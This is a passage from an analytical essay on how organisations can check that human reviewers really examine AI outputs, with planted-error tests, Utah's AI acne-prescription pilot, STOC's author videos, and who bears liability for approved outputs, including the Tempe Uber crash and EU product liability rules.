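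*r*<sub>new</sub> = *k* × *r*<sub>old</sub> ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*<sub>old</sub>)

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 tests, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. The airport aimed to put a false threat in 2.9 per cent of bags. At the same rate, Nora would see about six planted errors a day. One day of misses would be enough to raise serious doubt that she reads anything, but her employer would need more than three weeks of shifts to collect 100 results and over three months to collect 390. The numbers for text could be quite different, because nobody has shown that tests with false vote counts work like tests with X-ray images of knives.

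Reviewers can learn to recognise planted errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the test images, and 34 per cent appeared badly placed or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for bags. A screener who looks for signs of the test may get a high score and still miss a real weapon. A news site could reduce this problem by reusing AI mistakes that its editors had caught, since those are realistic by definition.

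Nora could also get a perfect score by rejecting every article. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that researchers on baggage screening address this problem by distinguishing four outcomes, depending on whether a threat was present and whether the screener reported one. A fair test of Nora would include articles that somebody had already verified and count how many of those she rejected.

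Planting errors can also help reviewers find real ones. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and planted threats make threats less rare for screeners and give them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. An editor who knows that six of today's 200 articles will be false has a reason to read them all.

The method must be administered carefully. The publishing system must block a planted article even if Nora approves it, and a hospital would have to use fictitious patients. Regulators must also make sure they receive all the results. In 2016 the GAO, the US congressional watchdog, found that airports had sent incomplete scores to the national database because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading.

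### Utah's acne prescriptions

A second reviewer who checks real outputs can find kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant in a test. Utah is using later review by physicians to decide how closely people need to supervise an AI that prescribes medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its app issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the software chooses from eight creams, gels and similar treatments, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

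For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the app sends prescriptions on its own and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, they review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly check, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10 per cent of prescriptions.

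Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the app can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95 per cent of its prescriptions and it has not missed any case that it should have stopped and sent to a physician. It also reports that two physicians review each prescription in the first stage.

Suppose the app, in its last stage, issues 200 prescriptions a week and physicians check 20 of them. If 2 per cent of prescriptions are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33 per cent. If physicians notice only 80 per cent of errors, the chance of finding one falls to 28 per cent. Physicians would need eight weekly samples for a better than 95 per cent chance of including an error. By then the app would have issued 1,600 prescriptions, about 32 of them wrong.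 With 20 checks a month, those eight samples would take eight months, most of the pilot.

A sample of this size can reveal a sudden, large failure, but it is slow to detect a small and steady one. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be much harder to defend for a drug that could damage a patient's liver before anyone drew the next sample. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more evidence in another pilot, in which a company called Legion renews prescriptions. Physicians must review 250 requests in advance and agree with more than 98 per cent, then review another 1,000 afterwards and agree with more than 99 per cent, before monthly random samples begin. If 2 per cent of the outputs were wrong, 250 cases would almost certainly include an error.

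*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which the American consumer group Public Citizen wrote before Nolla's pilot began, objects that stages like these make human review episodic rather than continuous. That is true, but continuous review of a system that is nearly always right tends to become a formality. A physician with 20 cases a week has time to study each photograph, but one with 200 may not.

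The more serious weakness is that the pilot measures the app by physicians' agreement with it, and a careless physician would also agree. A physician who approved every prescription unread would give the app a perfect score and help it qualify for less supervision. Nolla has an interest in a high score, and its chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. Its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also makes the company responsible for monitoring its own activities.

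Utah has one good safeguard against this. The state's medical licensing board, which had complained that nobody consulted it about Doctronic, chose a physician to oversee Nolla's prescription reviews. That physician could test the other doctors by adding a few fictitious patients who should not receive the drug, or by having a colleague choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice. Either method would help show whether doctors agree with the app because it is accurate or because they are not paying attention.

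### Asking for an explanation

An organisation can also ask the person who approved an output to explain it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this with paper authors. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers write that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem, and that they worried speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

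STOC 2027 requires every submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible and give the talk personally, though AI may help with the slides. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The recordings stay private, and nobody judges how polished they are.

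A recorded explanation of a proof tests whether an author understands it more than whether they checked it. An author may explain the central idea very well without having verified a calculation on page 40. They could also rehearse a script that AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. But learning to explain a difficult proof for half an hour takes work, and an author who has done that work is more likely to notice an error.

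The work falls mainly on authors. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, which would mean between 400 and 800 hours of video. Reviewers don't have to watch any of it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. They can therefore watch only the talks for papers they suspect, while every author has to prepare as if somebody will watch.

An inspector could question Nora in a similar way, but live. An honest editor may not remember one article among 200, so the inspector should let Nora open a few of yesterday's files and repeat the check in front of him. If one article takes her fifteen minutes, he will also learn that nobody could have checked it in 2.4 minutes.

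Notes that reviewers make at the time of a decision would help with checking it later. In the discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Remy Wehrung suggested that AI agents could record the circumstances of each decision automatically, because people will not document every one. Mototsugu Shiraki replied that such agents can confirm that a step took place but can't supply reasons the reviewer never gave. Shiraki is right about the reasons, but reviewers who had to give them for every approval would be tempted to have AI write them. Short notes on a few randomly chosen approvals, followed by an occasional conversation, would be harder to fake.

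### Monitoring the people who monitor AI

Employees may reasonably object to software that times everything they read. Employers can also turn those times into a quota, as Cigna did with its doctors' case counts, and then the measurement makes review worse. Scores on planted errors can lead to unfair penalties. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on such tests, and Buser and colleagues' results suggest that penalties based on a few dozen tests would often fall on screeners who were just unlucky.

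These are reasons to restrict how employers use the data, not to stop collecting it. An employer can tell staff about the tests in advance, use low scores to decide who needs training, and question a reviewer before disciplining her. A regulator checking whether a site's review works needs the whole team's results, and needs Nora's name only when investigating something she approved. Testing with planted errors also requires less surveillance than logging every click, because it records what a reviewer caught rather than how she spent each minute.

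Monitoring can protect reviewers too. If Nora is blamed for approving a false article, she can use a record of her workload to show that her employer gave her 200 articles a day, more than any editor could have read. Staff who object to being timed might accept a rule that recorded assigned workloads but used individual times only in investigations.

Journalists may also worry that an inspection could expose confidential sources. Time totals and planted errors don't show who supplied a story, but early drafts, edits and an editor's answers might. If Nora deleted a sentence because it pointed to a particular official, an inspector who compared the versions would be able to identify the official. A press council or another independent body could examine such articles and report only whether someone had checked them. For articles based on public documents, such as council minutes, the inspector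 can compare the versions himself without exposing a source.

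## Who answers for an approved output

Tests can show that Nora never checked an article, but they don't settle who should answer for the harm it causes. Nora approved it, her manager gave her 200 articles that day, the news site chose to publish on that scale with two editors, and a software company built the system that got the vote count wrong. The law could hold one or more of them responsible.

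The person who signed off on the output is the easiest to find and worked most directly with the text, but usually has little money and little control over the workload. A manager can change the workload, although outsiders may never learn who the manager is. The organisation holds the records and can pay compensation. The maker of the system can correct a fault for every customer at once, but seldom knows how long a particular reviewer spent on an output.

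| Case | Whose name the law requires | Who can face a penalty | What an enforcer must show | Record available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court briefs | The lawyer who signs | That lawyer, and sometimes the firm | A citation the signer did not check; no intent to deceive | The brief and the published cases |
| Supervising lawyers | Nobody as supervisor | The supervisor, and sometimes the firm | No reasonable effort to supervise | Firm policies and the supervisor's own account |
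| Police reports (California) | The officer who signs, and whoever used the AI | Nobody under SB 524 itself; the officer under ordinary rules | A false statement or a breach of agency policy | First AI draft, signed report, source of the footage |
| Published text (EU) | A person or body with editorial responsibility, possibly a company | The publisher | AI text on a public matter with no label and no real review | A review policy |
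| Insurance denials (California) | The reviewer, in letters to the treating provider | The insurer, and possibly the doctor through a medical board | No competent professional decided on the patient's own circumstances | The letter, plus case counts if the insurer keeps them |
| Dismissed drivers (EU) | Nobody | The company | A serious decision without meaningful human involvement | Whatever notes the company kept |
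| High-risk systems (EU, from December 2027) | Nobody, except people who verify face matches | The provider or deployer | Poor design for oversight, or an overseer without training, authority or support | System logs, usually with no duty to name the reviewer |

Only the row on supervising lawyers makes a manager answerable for managing badly. Judge Kang could sanction Webb because the legal profession already had a rule on supervision. No such rule covers whoever designed Cigna's scorecard or an employer who gives Ilse two days for 1,200 rejections. The table also shows that laws requiring a personal signature tend to punish the signer, while penalties on companies rarely depend on who did the review. California's insurance rules come closest to combining the two approaches.

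### Blame that lands on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains what can go wrong when the person who signs off on an output is held responsible for it. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which he or she had little control, and that this protects the reputation of the technology. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

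One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Rules can assign blame to the human supervisor in advance. Elish writes that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. A company that sells drafting software on the condition that a professional checks every output does much the same, because any error that reaches a reader then counts as the reviewer's.

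Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first, inquiries had already traced them to the software, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish infers that operators are most exposed to blame just after a highly publicised accident. She studies how people perceive blame, not legal liability, but she expects those perceptions to influence courts and official investigations.

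### The safety driver in Tempe

Elish also applied her idea to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, before investigators had published their final report. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer wanted Uber to share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

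Nobody prosecuted Uber. The Maricopa County Attorney's office had worked with the company before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

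The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, looked at both the driver and the company. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip while the phone streamed a television show. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a different phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

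The investigators also found that Uber's failures contributed. The company had no safety division. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and its software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although its test drivers encountered such pedestrians. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars.

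Uber could also have checked whether its drivers were watching the road, because a camera in each car filmed them. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber said they spot-checked it, but the company could not document how often because it recorded only the checks that found a violation. From April 2017 to February 2018, those checks caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, so the company knew about the problem. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. Afterwards, Uber put a second employee back in the car and installed cameras that alert both driver and supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

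NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments, she had a clear view of the road and was not looking at it, so prosecuting her was defensible. Elish's description is better supported by the fact that no one else was prosecuted. Uber had come to depend on one person to watch for failures in a system that seldom fails, and the NTSB points out that people are very poor at this.

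The only person a criminal court punished had no say in Uber's decisions to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking, remove the second employee and rarely check on drivers. None of this proves that Uber committed a crime. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and Polk may have had good reasons that she left out of her letter.

Many document reviewers have a better excuse than Vasquez did. Ilse had 48 seconds for each applicant, so she could not have verified Tomas's foreign certificate even with her full attention.

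### Arguments for personal liability

Personal liability gives reviewers a reason to pay attention, and experiments in which people expect to answer for their accuracy offer some support for this. The threat is strongest for reviewers who could lose a licence.

Facing personal risk for rushed work also helps employees refuse to rush, as it might have helped Debby Day at Cigna. A manager can much more easily turn down a request for more time if the employee risks nothing by working faster.

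Finally, a court has somebody to question. Even a signer who deserves no punishment can describe the workload, the instructions and the screen.

### Arguments against it, and some replies

An organisation can blame the reviewer and change nothing else. If the news site dismisses Nora and gives her successor the same 200 articles, readers are no safer. But this is an argument against punishing *only* the reviewer. A court can also punish the manager, as Kang did in *Hill*.

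Companies might also recruit people to absorb the blame, whom Elish calls "liability sponges". An insurer could pay a semi-retired doctor to sign 10,000 denials a month and promise to cover any fines. Courts can make this harder by forbidding reimbursement, as Kang did when he barred Webb's firm from paying his $1,001 penalty. Targeting the workload would be even better. A doctor who works 160 hours a month would have about 58 seconds for each denial. If the law treated signatures at that pace as no review at all, the insurer would gain nothing by paying her.

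The hardest objection concerns defensive behaviour. A frightened reviewer may reject or rewrite sound outputs because nobody will punish her for that. Let *q* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* her expected penalty for approving a wrong one, and *k* the cost to her of rejecting a correct one, such as extra work. If she can't tell whether the output is right, approving it is in her interest only when

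*q* × *L* < (1 − *q*) × *k*

If every wrong approval is discovered, a penalty of $10,000 and extra work worth $20 mean she should reject anything with more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong. If the system errs 2 per cent of the time, she would reject everything. But if only one wrong approval in 50 is discovered, her expected penalty falls to $200 and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent, so she would approve everything. The same fine can therefore lead her to reject everything or approve everything, in both cases without reading the output.

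Holding reviewers liable only for skipping a required check largely avoids this problem, because a reviewer who has made the check is not liable whether she approves or rejects the output. This works best where the check is easy to define and the reviewer controls her own time, as a lawyer in private practice often does. It works badly for Ilse and Nora, whose employers decide how long they have for each review. The law would also have to require their employers to give them enough time, and protect them from dismissal if they refuse to sign without it.

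### A named senior manager

British financial regulation can hold the people who set the workload accountable. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and similar rules now cover insurers and most other financial firms. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that part of the business, but they must show that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken. Legislators first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan.

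The case of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, is a useful precedent because it concerned a computer system he had not built. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 under its conduct rules for senior managers because he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million, and neither penalty depended on finding the engineer who made the mistake.

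A comparable rule for AI would require the news site to name the manager who decides how many articles each editor receives. That manager would have to explain how two editors could check 400 articles a day, and could not just answer that Nora had approved them.

Companies could game this too, by giving the title to a junior compliance officer with no budget, which would shift the blame to another powerless person. Regulators should therefore require that the title go to someone who controls the number of reviewers and their workload, and should judge that person by the steps they took, not by whether an error occurred.

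### Shared liability and missing records

Under joint liability, an injured person does not have to find out who inside an organisation was most at fault. California already makes law firms share most sanctions that an opponent obtains against their lawyers for unverified citations. A general rule for legally required review could let the victim recover from the organisation, which would then have a financial reason to supervise its reviewers. But a large company may simply pay, so joint liability complements naming a responsible manager and does not replace it.

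Neither rule helps much if nobody can tell what happened. Under a presumption of fault, if the organisation could not show who reviewed an output, a court would assume that nobody had reviewed it adequately unless the organisation proved otherwise.

The EU considered a related idea in the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof for people seeking compensation for harm caused by AI. Under the European Commission's proposal, if a defendant withheld evidence that a court had ordered it to disclose, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022), the Commission preferred presumptions that a defendant could rebut to a complete reversal of the burden of proof, which it thought might hamper innovation.

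That presumption covered only evidence an employer had "at its disposal", so one that never recorded its reviews would have had nothing to withhold. The law must therefore specify which records an organisation has to keep, such as the reviewer's name, the time and the approved version, before a missing record can count against it. Such a rule would have given Uber a reason to log every spot-check, including those that found nothing wrong.

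An honest company can lose its records when a server fails, and it would be unfair to treat the loss as proof of negligence. But the company could still rebut the presumption with backups, staffing records or the reviewer's testimony. A time limit on the duty to keep records would protect it from very old claims.

### When the maker pays for an output that a human approved

Human approval does not necessarily protect the company that built the system. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software is a product under the directive, and the preamble (European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) treats the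 provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

Under Article 13, the maker's liability does not shrink because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Suppose defective hospital software recommends ten times the correct dose, a doctor approves it without reading it, and the patient's kidneys fail. The maker owes the patient full compensation however careless the doctor was, though the patient's own negligence could reduce her claim. National law determines whether the maker can then recover a share from the hospital.

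The maker's better defence is that the software was not defective, because its instructions told doctors to check every dose. Courts must consider both the instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the preamble, includes use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". After decades of research on automation bias, a maker can hardly claim that it could not foresee a doctor trusting the software. It might still argue that approving a dose without reading it breaches professional duty and is therefore not lawful behaviour. The patient's case would be stronger if the screen had hidden information the doctor needed to check the dose.

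The directive also helps claimants with proof. A court must presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The preamble applies the second ground to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. If proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, she may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

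The directive would have changed the legal position in the Tempe case if Uber had first put the car into service in the EU after the start date. Uber would have counted as the manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes companies that develop products for their own use. If Herzberg's family had proved a defect, Vasquez's distraction would not have reduced their compensation, although Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk might have.

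### Harms the directive leaves out

Most of the seven cases involve harm that a product liability claim does not cover. The directive compensates for death, personal injury, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves. Tomas could not use it to claim for a lost job opportunity, nor could a driver who lost only income. It is most likely to help patients injured by a high-risk medical device or a wrong treatment recommendation.

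Courts will also have to decide whether product liability covers errors in AI-written text. The preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. A maker could argue that a wrong dose in a drafted letter is only information. The patient would reply that she is suing over the software that generated it. Her argument seems stronger, because the preamble expressly includes AI systems in the definition.

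Patients may also have to wait for their own country's law. Countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other countries had published drafts. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, although its government had said it would meet the deadline. A directive does not normally let one private party sue another until national law implements it, so a late government could leave a patient relying on older rules. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive in any case, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for a time.

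Britain may also start treating software and AI as products. Its Law Commission opened a consultation on the question in October 2026 and is due to publish its final report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

The AI Liability Directive would have reached further, applying to any type of damage and to anyone at fault, including a deployer. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission published the formal withdrawal that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

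Even if it had become law, the directive might not have helped people harmed by approved outputs. The European Commission meant to exclude damage that followed from a person's assessment and action when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. It reasoned that such damage is no harder to trace to a person than damage that doesn't involve AI. That is true when the person made an assessment, but Ilse confirmed 1,200 rejections in two days. To use rules designed to make proof easier, Tomas would first have had to prove that she had not assessed his application. The exclusion would also have given employers another reason to add a nominal reviewer.

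With the proposal gone, national law still largely governs liability for harm caused by AI, as Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) explains. Outside product liability, someone in Tomas's position will usually have to show that the employer or the provider was at fault, and the best evidence will be in their files.
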